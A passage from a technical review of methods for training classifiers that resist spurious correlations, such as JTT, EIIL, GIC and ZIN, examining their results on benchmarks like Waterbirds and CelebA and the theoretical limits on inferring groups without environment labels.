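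On MultiNLI the low precision has a different cause, since the three classes are the same size. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words that define the spurious attribute. The reference model misclassified about 30% of all pairs. About 96% of these errors were pairs without any negation word, so a misleading "never" or "nobody" can't explain them. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, is only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data.

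The CivilComments error set is about as large as the whole class of toxic comments, which make up 11.3% of the training data. A reference model that classified nearly every comment as non-toxic would produce an error set of that size. The overall figures don't show whether this happened, but it would be consistent with Liu and colleagues' remark that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

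### Why the wrong examples can be useful

Liu and colleagues then changed the Waterbirds error set in two ways and retrained the final model after each change. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when they removed all the waterbirds on water, but only to 86% when they replaced each image with a random one from the same group. They conclude that the mix of groups in the error set matters but the exact images don't seem to.

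The first result looks odd, since removing aligned images ought to make the error set better. But JTT gives every error 100 copies on Waterbirds, and the effect of those copies depends on the whole mix. From the rebuilt error set, one can calculate how well the background predicts the bird in the data that the second model receives:

| Training data | Waterbirds among images with water | Waterbirds among images with land | Images whose background matches the bird |
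|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 2% | 95% |
| Both classes reweighted to equal size | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| JTT, 100 copies of each error | 67% | 56% | 61% |
| The same, without waterbirds on water in the error set | 13% | 56% | 29% |

With the full error set, the background barely predicts the type of bird. If the waterbirds on water are removed from the set, a water background predicts a landbird instead of a waterbird, because these aligned images no longer offset the landbirds on water, which also get 100 copies each.

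This assumes that the number of copies stayed at 100, which Liu and colleagues don't specify. If it did, the loss of 6 points may partly come from using too many copies for the new error set. As in the invented set of 100 photographs, an error set with only the conflicting images would need about 19 copies of each. Low precision is therefore not a defect in itself, as long as someone can adjust the number of copies to suit the reference model's errors. Liu and colleagues did this with group-labelled validation data.

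The swap result is also weaker than it looks for waterbirds on land, the group that matters most. The error set already contains 49 of the 56 images in that group, so if no replacement image was used twice, at least 42 of those 49 must have stayed in the set. The test is much more informative about landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, the two other large parts of the error set, because each group has plenty of other images.

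### Would simple rebalancing do as well?

If the exact images don't matter, perhaps JTT works because it changes the proportions of the training data, and one could do that without a reference model. Class labels are always available, so the obvious test is to balance the classes.

Idrissi and colleagues ran this test. They gave every method 50 random combinations of settings on each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. *Class reweighting* draws examples so that each class appears equally often in training, and *class subsampling* deletes examples from the larger classes until all are the same size. The worst-group accuracies were:

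| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting (needs group labels) | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |

JTT's advantage over ERM almost disappears, except on CivilComments, where class reweighting achieves the same. Class reweighting also has two fewer settings to tune and takes about half as long per epoch. The two-point difference between the means is too small to show that class reweighting is better than JTT, since JTT's result on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across runs. But these results suggest that much of the gain Liu and colleagues measured came from comparing JTT with a weak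 ERM model. Later papers still make this comparison. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), which proposes another way to find the small groups, lists ERM at 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. In its table, JTT improves the mean over the four datasets from 61.2% to 77.4%.

A different experiment tests directly whether errors are a good choice of examples. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, first trained a network by ERM and then adjusted only its last layer, using a small selection of examples that the network had not trained on. They balanced the classes in every case and varied how they chose the examples:

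| Choice of examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Largest errors of the trained network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 77.6% |
| Largest errors of an early-stopped network | 92.2% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 65.8% | 77.9% |
| Largest disagreements between the two networks | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 81.7% |

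On average, random examples did slightly better than errors. The Waterbirds results are not very informative, because the held-out birds of each type are split evenly between the two backgrounds, so a random choice is already well balanced. On the other datasets, errors were 7 or 8 points better than random examples for MultiNLI but about 15 to 18 points worse for CivilComments.

LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell during training, whereas JTT assumes that an early network does badly on the worst group and a later one does better. Disagreements between the two networks don't depend on which one relies more on the spurious feature, which may be why selecting examples by disagreement worked on all four datasets. The networks also had trouble learning from errors. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the selected errors was as low as 0% after the last layer was adjusted,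 apparently because those examples were too hard to fit without changing the rest of the network.

The same experiments show the effect of class balance alone. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on the whole held-out set, balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy from 41.9% to 73.7% on CelebA and from 57.6% to 80.4% on CivilComments. Balancing the groups gave 87.0% and 81.8%. Class balance therefore nearly matched group balance on CivilComments, where they scored four coarse groups, but not on CelebA.

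Class balancing can also fail. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained large pretrained networks for a long time without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, reweighting the classes helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to about the level of unbalanced training. They think the networks overfitted to the small group in the rare class, such as blond men, because training repeated those few examples too often.

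Deleting examples to equalise the classes avoided the collapse on CelebA, where it raised the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did harm on Waterbirds, where it discarded more than two thirds of the landbirds and cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Deletion is therefore risky when the larger class contains a small group of its own.

The evidence supports the view that rebalancing explains much of JTT's success, but JTT changes the data differently from class balancing. In the Waterbirds calculation, equal classes leave 95% of the birds on the matching background, while JTT's copies reduce this to about 61%. Class balancing can still raise worst-group accuracy because the worst group in both image datasets belongs to the rarer class, so making the model predict "waterbird" or "blond" more often will help. JTT does this too, since about 64% of the images in its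 enlarged Waterbirds set show waterbirds. A benchmark in which the worst group belonged to the common class would separate the two effects better.

### More accurate ways to infer groups

Other researchers have tried to recover the annotated groups more precisely. Kumar uses a fully trained network, which makes no errors on its training data, to find conflicting examples. The idea is that the network classifies aligned images by a shared rule but has memorised each conflicting one, so its predictions for the conflicting images should change more easily. Kumar blurs every training image and flags those whose predictions change.

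On Waterbirds, blurring flagged 462 images, of which 169 were conflicting. Its recall was 70% and its precision 37%, compared with 49% and 46% for JTT's rebuilt error set. About 255 of its 293 false positives were landbirds on land, a group almost absent from JTT's error set. Blurring found 70% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 88% for JTT, but it found nearly twice as many of the landbirds on water as JTT did.

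Kumar then trained a new model with equal weight on each inferred group. It reached 80.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 85.8% with the true groups. The inferred groups, though inaccurate, gave more than 80% of the improvement over ERM that the true groups gave, but this is a single run on one dataset.

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, add a second source of information. Their method, GIC, uses a comparison dataset in which the groups occur in somewhat different proportions. It trains a classifier whose output $\hat a$ is a guess at the spurious attribute, by minimising

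$$H(y,\hat a) \;-\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid \hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid \hat a)\big).$$

The first term is the cross entropy between the guess and the label *y*, which is small if the guess predicts the label in the training data. The second term measures how much the relationship between guess and label differs between the two datasets, and γ sets its weight. A classifier that recognised backgrounds would gain from both terms, while one that recognised birds would gain only from the first, because the relationship between bird and label is the same in both datasets. If γ is zero, or if the two datasets have the same mix of groups, the method reduces to ordinary ERM and gives the same groups as a reference model's errors would.

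Han and Zou report that GIC found more than 60% of the examples in the small groups on all four of their datasets, and more than 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and the coloured digits. To test whether better groups lead to better models, they used groups from three sources with four training methods. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Source of the groups | Group DRO | Subsampling | Upsampling | Mixup |
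|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of an ERM model | 75.6% | 79.4% | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| EIIL's search | 77.2% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 85.7% |
| GIC | 80.2% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 86.3% |

*Mixup* here means blending pairs of images with the same label but from different inferred groups. GIC's groups worked best with every training method, but the choice of training method mattered at least as much. With plain ERM errors, switching from group DRO to upsampling, which is JTT's approach, gained 8.2 points. Replacing those errors with GIC's groups gained 4.6 points with group DRO and 0.3 with upsampling. Group DRO reached 89.9% with the true groups, so inaccurate groups seem to lower its accuracy more than that of the other methods.

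GIC needs comparison data, though, and Han and Zou mostly used the benchmarks' validation sets. The Waterbirds validation set has evenly split backgrounds, so it differs unusually clearly from the training data. If no such data exist, Han and Zou suggest resampling the training set based on an ERM model's errors, so the method would again depend on which examples that model gets right.

Some of GIC's disagreements with the annotators follow visible features of the images. On CelebA, 91.7% of its mistakes were women, typically with short hair, whom it grouped with the men, and most of the rest were men with long hair. On Waterbirds, it tended to count water backgrounds with prominent trees as land. Measured against the annotations, these are mistakes, and they hurt methods that resample the data, because short-haired blond women take places meant for blond men. With Mixup, however, GIC's groups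 gave 89.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, about the same as the 89.3% that Han and Zou list for a Mixup method with the true groups. They suggest that blending in a short-haired woman may break the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance better than blending in a long-haired man. If a network relies on hair length, the annotated attribute "male" only approximates the spurious feature.

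## What happens when the easy feature is the legitimate one?

Inaccurate groups can still help on Waterbirds because the reference model relies heavily on the background, which people consider spurious. If a reference model relies on the core feature instead, its errors are the examples where that feature doesn't predict the label, and the second model learns to use the feature less. The procedure gives the developer no warning when this happens.

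### Changing which feature predicts better

The two-class coloured digits of Creager and colleagues show this reversal within a single dataset. EIIL raised test accuracy from 13.8% to 68.4% when they flipped 25% of the labels, but it failed when they flipped fewer than 10%. They chose the colours after flipping the labels, so colour matched the label in 85% of the training images however many labels they flipped, while shape became a worse predictor as they flipped more. Wrong labels can also contaminate an error set in other ways, but here flipping only determines which feature predicts the label better.

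A calculation with 5% of the labels flipped shows why EIIL fails once the reference model has learned shape. A reference model that uses only shape misclassifies exactly the images with flipped labels, so shape matches the label in none of its errors and in all the other images. Colour matches the label in 85% of the images in each group. An invariant learner therefore relies on colour, because its match rate is the same in both groups, while that of shape changes completely. The learner then fails on the test images, where colour matches only 10% of the labels.

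The problem is the reference model, not the search for environments, because EIIL worked at every rate when the reference model was hand-coded to use colour. But hand-coding it requires knowing that colour is spurious, and a developer who knows that has less need for EIIL.

Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did better than ERM but worse than IRM with the environments that come with the dataset. The two features predict equally well at 15%, so EIIL still helped somewhat when shape was the slightly better predictor, perhaps because the reference model used both features.

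Creager and colleagues leave open how to choose a reference model in general. They suggest using validation data that reflect the change the developer expects after deployment, and choosing a reference model that does much worse on those data than on the training data. With coloured digits, this would favour a model that relies on colour over one that relies on shape. But someone would first have to collect images in which colour predicts the label less reliably, which requires some idea of what might change.

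EIIL's success on census data also depended on a spurious feature that predicted the label well in training. Creager and colleagues resampled the records so that a person's race and sex predicted the income label with 94% accuracy in training and 6% in the test set. ERM reached 31.1% accuracy on the test set, and EIIL reached 78.8%.

### Two causal stories for the same images

A better algorithm might seem able to tell which of the two features is legitimate. But as Lin and colleagues proved, the training data may not contain the answer. In their example, every image has a shape, a colour and a label, each with two possible values. Both labels are equally common, and the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

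$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{shape and colour both match the label}) &= 0.6375\\
P(\text{only shape matches}) &= 0.1125\\
P(\text{only colour matches}) &= 0.2125\\
P(\text{neither matches}) &= 0.0375
\end{aligned}
$$

Shape matches the label in 0.6375 + 0.1125 = 75% of the images, and colour in 85%. Either of two processes, each with two environments of equal size, could have produced these data.

- **Shape is legitimate.** The label depends on the shape and matches it 75% of the time. The colour then depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second.
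- **Colour is legitimate.** The label depends on the colour and matches it 85% of the time. The shape then depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of each combination in each environment:

| Combination | Shape legitimate, environment 1 | Shape legitimate, environment 2 | Colour legitimate, environment 1 | Colour legitimate, environment 2 | Average under either story |
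|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 60.0% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Only shape matches | 15.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Only colour matches | 20.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

The four environments all differ, but mixing the two environments of either story gives the same data. More images would not show which story is true, since they would only make the estimates of the same four probabilities more precise. A developer who knew which environment each image came from could easily tell by checking whether shape or colour matches the label equally often in both environments.

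Splitting the images by a reference model's errors can't replace this information. If the reference model uses colour, its errors are the 15% of images where colour doesn't match the label. Shape matches the label in 0.1125/0.15 = 75% of the errors and in 0.6375/0.85 = 75% of the other images, so shape looks stable. If the reference model uses shape instead, colour matches the label in 85% of the images in each group, so colour looks stable. Either split makes the reference model's feature look spurious, whichever feature is actually spurious.

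Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to any such mixture of environments. There is always another causal process that produces exactly the same inputs and labels but has different legitimate features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process.

To prove this, they swap the roles of the features. Let $X_v$ be the legitimate feature, $X_s$ the spurious one and $Y$ the label. The new process first draws $X_s$ as it occurs in the data, then draws a label with the frequencies that go with that value of $X_s$, and finally draws $X_v$ with the frequencies that go with both. By the ordinary rules of probability,

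$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s) = P(X_v,X_s,Y),$$

so the new process reproduces the original data. In this process $X_s$ is the direct cause of the label, which is how Lin and colleagues define a legitimate feature. If there are several legitimate features, they swap only one of them.

The theorem doesn't show that the second process is plausible. In Waterbirds, the background would help determine the label, and the two would then determine the bird in the picture. People reject this explanation because they know how the dataset was made and what "waterbird" means, but a learning algorithm given only images and labels has neither piece of information.

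### The same method on both stories

To test this, Lin and colleagues built both versions of the coloured digits. In each test set, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, while the legitimate feature was as reliable as in training.

| Method | Environments given? | Shape legitimate: training | Shape legitimate: test | Colour legitimate: training | Colour legitimate: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
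| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well when shape is the legitimate feature and very badly when colour is. Its training accuracy is close to 75% in both versions, as expected of a model that uses shape. The training accuracies of ERM and Learning from Failure also hardly change. Only IRM, which received the environments, switches features between the versions.

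A model that uses only shape should get 75% on one test and 10% on the other, for a total of 85 points. One that uses only colour should get 10% and 85%, for a total of 95. The actual totals are 85.0 for EIIL, 94.6 for ERM and 95.4 for Learning from Failure. Without environments, doing better on one version meant doing worse on the other. IRM, which is given environments, has a total of 151.1.

Learning from Failure should have moved its final model away from the easy feature, but that model seems to have relied mostly on colour in both versions. So an error-based method can fail even in the version that fits its assumption.

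### Separating ease from predictive strength

In these two versions, colour is both easier to learn and the better predictor. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) added two versions in which shape predicts better, to vary ease and predictive strength separately. They inferred groups with cross-risk minimisation, which uses the mistakes two networks make on images outside their own half of the training data, and then trained a final model with group DRO. In every test set, the spurious feature again matched the label only 10% of the time.

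| Legitimate feature | Its agreement with the label | Spurious feature | Its agreement in training | ERM | Error-based groups | Legitimate feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (hard) | 75% | Colour (easy) | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape (hard) | 85% | Colour (easy) | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour (easy) | 75% | Shape (hard) | 85% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour (easy) | 85% | Shape (hard) | 75% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

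Error-based groups improved on ERM by 34 and 15 points in the two versions where shape was legitimate, and did worse than ERM by 35 and 28 points in the two where colour was. This held regardless of which feature predicted better.

The direction of the effects is more trustworthy than the exact accuracies. The first and last rows have the same pooled training data, as do the two middle rows, so the 95-point limit should apply to each pair here too. But ERM totals 122 and 142 points on the two pairs, and the error-based groups total 128 and 122. A single model that follows shape and colour when they agree can't produce such results. Something besides the pooled images must have differed within each pair, perhaps the validation data used to choose settings.

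The second row seems to contradict Creager and colleagues, whose method failed when shape was clearly the better predictor, but the difference may come from the reference models. In Fazla and Hashemi's formula for initial learning speed, the factor 2α − 1 is 0.5 for colour and 0.7 for shape in the second row, so a network would learn colour first if colour were more than 1.4 times as strong as shape. Cross-risk minimisation amplifies the confident mistakes that its networks make early in training, which favours whichever feature they learn first. Creager and colleagues trained their reference model by ERM for 1,000 steps, long enough for it to learn shape when shape predicted better.

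So "whatever the first model relies on" can mean the easiest feature or the most predictive one, depending on how developers train that model.

In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, neither feature had an obvious advantage in ease, because each was a single noisy number. The spurious feature's link with the label weakened halfway through the period in which they simulated data collection. They tested each model in four settings where this link had different strengths, and the table gives the accuracy in the worst setting:

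| Agreement of the legitimate feature | Average agreement of the spurious feature | ERM | EIIL | IRM with the true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 65.3% |

EIIL did about 40 points worse than ERM in the first row, the only case where the legitimate feature predicted better on average. In the other rows it did no worse than ERM, and its advantage grew as the spurious feature became more dominant. A developer who saw only the pooled data would not know which row applied.

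### Can an assumption replace the missing information?

The theorem rules out methods that work for every possible process, but a method could still work if it assumed something about the process. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) tried this for graphs, which are networks of connected points such as the atoms of a molecule. The core feature is a part of the graph, such as a group of atoms that determines how a drug acts.

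They prove a similar impossibility result for graphs and then add two assumptions. The first is that how well each spurious pattern predicts the label varies across environments. The second is that either the core pattern or the spurious one is the better predictor in every environment. They write that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

This doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In the counterexample, colour is the better predictor in both environments under both stories, so both stories satisfy the assumption. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved for their method, GALA, also has a third condition. GALA splits the graphs by whether an assistant model classifies them correctly. Roughly, the condition is that the strongest spurious patterns in the two parts are unrelated within each class. This again assumes something about what the reference model has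 learned.

GALA did well in experiments whether the core pattern or the spurious one was stronger. When the core pattern agreed with the label 80% of the time and the spurious one 60%, GALA reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for ERM and 77.0% for EIIL. When the figures were 70% and 90%, it reached 72.5%, compared with 42.7% and 39.7%. So at least one method that splits data by errors can work when the core feature is stronger. But no two of the four artificial datasets are the same except for which pattern is core and which is spurious, so the experiments don't test the case in which identical training data have two different right answers.

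### Adding information about where the data came from

In *ZIN*, Lin and colleagues' own remedy is to use *auxiliary variables*, which are facts recorded alongside each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. They are often much cheaper to collect than group labels, and nobody has to decide in advance how to divide the data into environments.

A small network ρ reads only the auxiliary variables *Z* of an example and divides the example among *K* environments. At the same time, the main model learns a representation Φ and one shared classifier ω. The objective is

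$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

*R* is the average loss, and $R_k$ is the part of it that comes from environment *k*. The bracket measures how much better a classifier $\omega_k$ fitted to that environment would do than the shared one. If the representation contains a feature whose relationship to the label changes between environments, the fitted classifiers do better than the shared one and the penalty grows. The network ρ is trained to find the division into environments with the largest penalty, and the main model is trained to reduce that penalty.

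For this to find the legitimate features, *Z* must meet two conditions. Let $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once something is known. The first condition is that, for every possible division ρ,

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_v).$$

Once the legitimate features are known, the auxiliary information must tell nothing more about the label. The second condition is that for every spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is some division for which

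$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z)) \ge C > 0.$$

The relationship between each spurious feature and the label must therefore change for some values of the auxiliary variables. Under further technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient. The method may discard a legitimate feature if the first condition fails, and may keep a spurious one if the second fails.

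The label doesn't qualify, and neither does a variable that directly causes it or results from it. The identity of each example doesn't qualify either, which excludes EIIL, because it chooses an environment for every example separately. With that freedom, a search could put all the digits whose shape doesn't match their label into one environment, which would make shape look unreliable even though it is a legitimate feature. A search that can group examples only by collection time can't do this if the mismatches are unrelated to time.

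In the experiment with the two noisy numbers, Lin and colleagues gave their method the time of collection. The method's worst accuracy was within one point of IRM's in all six rows, and it was 85.4% in the row where EIIL got 16.8%.

The remedy helped less on real data. One task was to predict whether a person in CelebA is smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. The worst test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. Lin and colleagues' method reached 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", a doubtful choice under the first condition because smiling raises the cheeks.

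The researchers trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa, then tested them on Africa. Using location as the auxiliary variable gave 66.1% accuracy and using climate gave 62.5%, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. They attribute the weaker result for climate to its violating the first condition, since climate itself helps predict what grows in a place. They suspect EIIL did well here because its reference model had learned the spurious features as intended.

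Checking the first condition requires knowing the legitimate features, which the method is supposed to find, so developers have to rely on what they know about how the data came about. This is usually easier than naming the spurious feature. For example, a developer who has never thought about backgrounds can still be fairly sure that the time of day doesn't change what makes a bird a waterbird.

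Good environments also have to differ enough. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both environments of the counterexample, knowing the environments would be useless. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in a linear model that if the environments don't shift the spurious features, the legitimate ones can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one version of their model, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the size of these shifts, so halving the shifts quadruples the number of examples needed. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

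Two environments may also be too few to identify a single stable set of features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives an example with two features, where the first alone and the pair together both look stable across two environments. In a third environment, only the first feature remains stable.

### The reply that easy features are usually shortcuts

Defenders of error-based methods can accept this and still argue that the easy feature is rarely the legitimate one. Pezeshki and colleagues agree that learning without information about environments is impossible in general. They recommend their method for problems where the developer wants the model to ignore the feature it learns fastest, and they say this feature is often a spurious shortcut.

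Some evidence supports the reply. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) suppresses the features that a network finds easiest and reports relative gains of 3.2%, 4% and 11.1% over earlier methods on three sets of photographs. In one experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfect predictors, and the networks used only the simple one.

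The 2020 experiment shows that a network may ignore useful features, but not that the feature it relies on is usually spurious. The gains on photographs are more relevant, but researchers test debiasing on those datasets, as they do on Waterbirds and CelebA, because the datasets contain a known shortcut that ordinary training picks up. Success on them therefore can't show how common such shortcuts are elsewhere.

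*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often credit networks' preference for simple functions with helping them generalise, in the spirit of Occam's razor, but its own results show that the preference can do harm even in balanced data without obvious shortcuts. Marty and colleagues call the preference a double-edged sword because it can also keep a network from learning complicated cues that work only in the training environments.

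Better evidence would come from a sample of ordinary tasks that nobody had selected for a known shortcut. For each task, researchers could train a reference model, identify the feature it relies on, and check whether that feature still predicts the label in data from new places or times. The share of features that fail this check would estimate how often the reply is right. This share may differ between fields, so a high share for medical images would be weak evidence about text.

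One experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues comes closer to this. It used five collections of images that differ in style or source, such as photographs and drawings, and have no deliberately planted cue. Combining inferred environments with an invariant learner called CORAL raised accuracy on the worst test environment in all five, by 1.3 to 4.8 points over ERM. The comparison also changed the learner from ERM to CORAL, so the inferred environments may not account for all of the gain. But if they had regularly steered the model away from legitimate features, accuracy would probably have fallen on at least some of the collections.

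How often the easy feature must be spurious for error-based groups to be worth using depends on how much they help when it is spurious and how much they hurt when it is legitimate. In the four versions of the coloured digits, they gained about 25 points on average when the easy feature was spurious and lost about 32 when it was legitimate. At those rates, the easy feature would have to be spurious in about 56% of cases for the method to break even with ERM. This figure is only illustrative because the exact accuracies are in doubt, and a developer who cares more about one kind of failure would need a different threshold.

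## What happens when the core feature is hard, or both features are about equally hard?

In the cases so far, the reference model relied mainly on one of the two features. If the features are about equally hard to learn, a network may learn both at the same time, and its errors then don't clearly identify either. Even when the background is easier than the bird overall, some birds may be much harder to recognise than others, and images of those birds can end up in the error set although the background suggests the correct label.

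### Learning both features at once

Error-based methods need a moment in training when the network has learned the spurious feature but not the core feature. The theory of learning order promises such a moment only if the spurious feature is much easier. To find out what happens otherwise, Qiu and colleagues compared parities (products of +1 and −1 values) with a second kind of feature, the *staircase function*, which adds up products of increasing length and takes the sign of the total:

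$$\mathrm{sc}_d(x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d\ge 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each product acts like a vote, and the majority decides. With three values, it works like this:

| Input | Parity | Three votes | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | +1, +1, −1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +1 | +1, −1, +1 | +1 |

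A network that has learned to use only the first value is right on six of the eight possible inputs (75%) for the staircase function and on four for the parity, which is no better than chance.

A reference model's errors are a poor guide to the groups when the model has only partly learned the spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature is a three-value staircase that agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, and the reference model has learned only its first value. The model then misclassifies a quarter of the aligned examples and three quarters of the conflicting ones. These errors make up 22.5% and 7.5% of the data, so three out of four errors are aligned examples. If the spurious feature were a fully learned parity instead, the errors would be exactly the 10% of examples that conflict.

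In practice, the core feature also makes the groups harder to infer. If it is also a staircase, it starts with a single value, and the network can learn the first steps of both features together. The network may then classify a conflicting example correctly because the early core steps happen to give the right label.

### Testing JTT and SPARE

Qiu and colleagues measured how well two methods recover the conflicting examples. One was JTT. The other was SPARE, which Yang and colleagues proposed together with their theorem on early training. SPARE sorts the training examples into clusters by the network's outputs in the first epochs, then draws examples from small clusters more often. According to the theorem, the outputs for aligned and conflicting examples differ by an amount proportional to

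$$\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{K-k}{n},$$

where $\lVert v_s\rVert$ is the strength of the spurious feature, *K* and *k* are the sizes of the aligned and conflicting groups, and *n* is the number of examples. The clusters are distinct only if this difference is large compared with the noise in the outputs.

To score the methods, Qiu and colleagues used the *Jaccard score*. If *A* is the set of examples that a method picks out and *B* is the set that really conflicts, the score is

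$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The half-learned staircase above would score 7.5/32.5, or 0.23.

Both methods recovered the conflicting examples well on parity data, where the network learns the spurious feature long before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues then tried two harder datasets:

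- In the *hard staircase* data, the spurious feature used 10 values and the core feature 14, and they agreed in 90% of 60,000 examples.
- In the *hard Domino* data, each image consisted of two joined photographs. The core feature was whether one showed a cat or a dog, and the spurious feature was whether the other showed a truck or a car. They agreed in 95% of the images. In the usual version of this dataset, trucks and cars are the core feature and handwritten digits are the spurious one.

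On both the staircase and Domino data, the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5. Qiu and colleagues inferred the groups again after every epoch, so stopping training at a different time would not have helped. When they trained a second model with the best groups they had found, worst-group accuracy didn't improve. It was 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the Domino data, where guessing would give 50%.

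The accuracies are stronger evidence than the Jaccard scores, because an error set with a low score can still be useful. JTT's rebuilt error set for Waterbirds has 258 images, 118 of them conflicting. The dataset has 240 conflicting images, so the Jaccard score is only 118/380, or 0.31. JTT still improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, using a number of copies of the error images that suited the mix of errors.

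The networks had partly learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues report that networks trained without a spurious link averaged 88% accuracy across groups on the staircase examples and 85% on the Domino images. Networks trained on the biased data reached 81% and about 78% after only their last layer was retrained on balanced data. The biased networks therefore already contained much of the necessary information, and balanced data were enough for the last layer to use it, but the error-based methods lacked a way to find the groups.

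The losses may still contain some of that information. Qiu and colleagues also ranked examples by loss and found that conflicting ones tended to come near the top, but someone without group labels would not know how far down the list to go.

The blurring test also avoids relying on a particular moment in training. Kumar points out that it needs only a finished model and two passes over each image, whereas most signals for inferring groups come from early training. But its success on Waterbirds is little evidence that it would work on features of similar difficulty, because the background there is easy to learn. If a network had learned both features thoroughly, it might not need to memorise the conflicting examples, and blurring could then affect both groups in much the same way.

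### Why one loss value mixes two kinds of difficulty

Class imbalance probably explains many of the waterbirds on water in JTT's error set, but others may be hard to classify, such as a duck half hidden by reeds.

The table below applies the two-part model of Fazla and Hashemi to five images. The invented values are positive if the bird or the background favours the correct label and negative if it favours the wrong one:

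| Image of a waterbird | Bird | Background | Total | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, open water | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 | 0.08 | Right |
| Half-hidden bird, open water | −0.7 | +1.5 | +0.8 | 0.37 | Right |
| Half-hidden bird, misty pond | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | Wrong |
| Clear bird, forest | +1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | Wrong |
| Half-hidden bird, forest | −0.7 | −1.5 | −2.2 | 2.31 | Wrong |

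The bird on the misty pond, a hard aligned image, has the same loss as the clear bird in the forest, an easy conflicting one. The loss depends only on the total, so no threshold can separate them, and JTT would copy both equally often. Copies of the forest image would weaken the link between water and waterbirds, while copies of the pond image would strengthen it.

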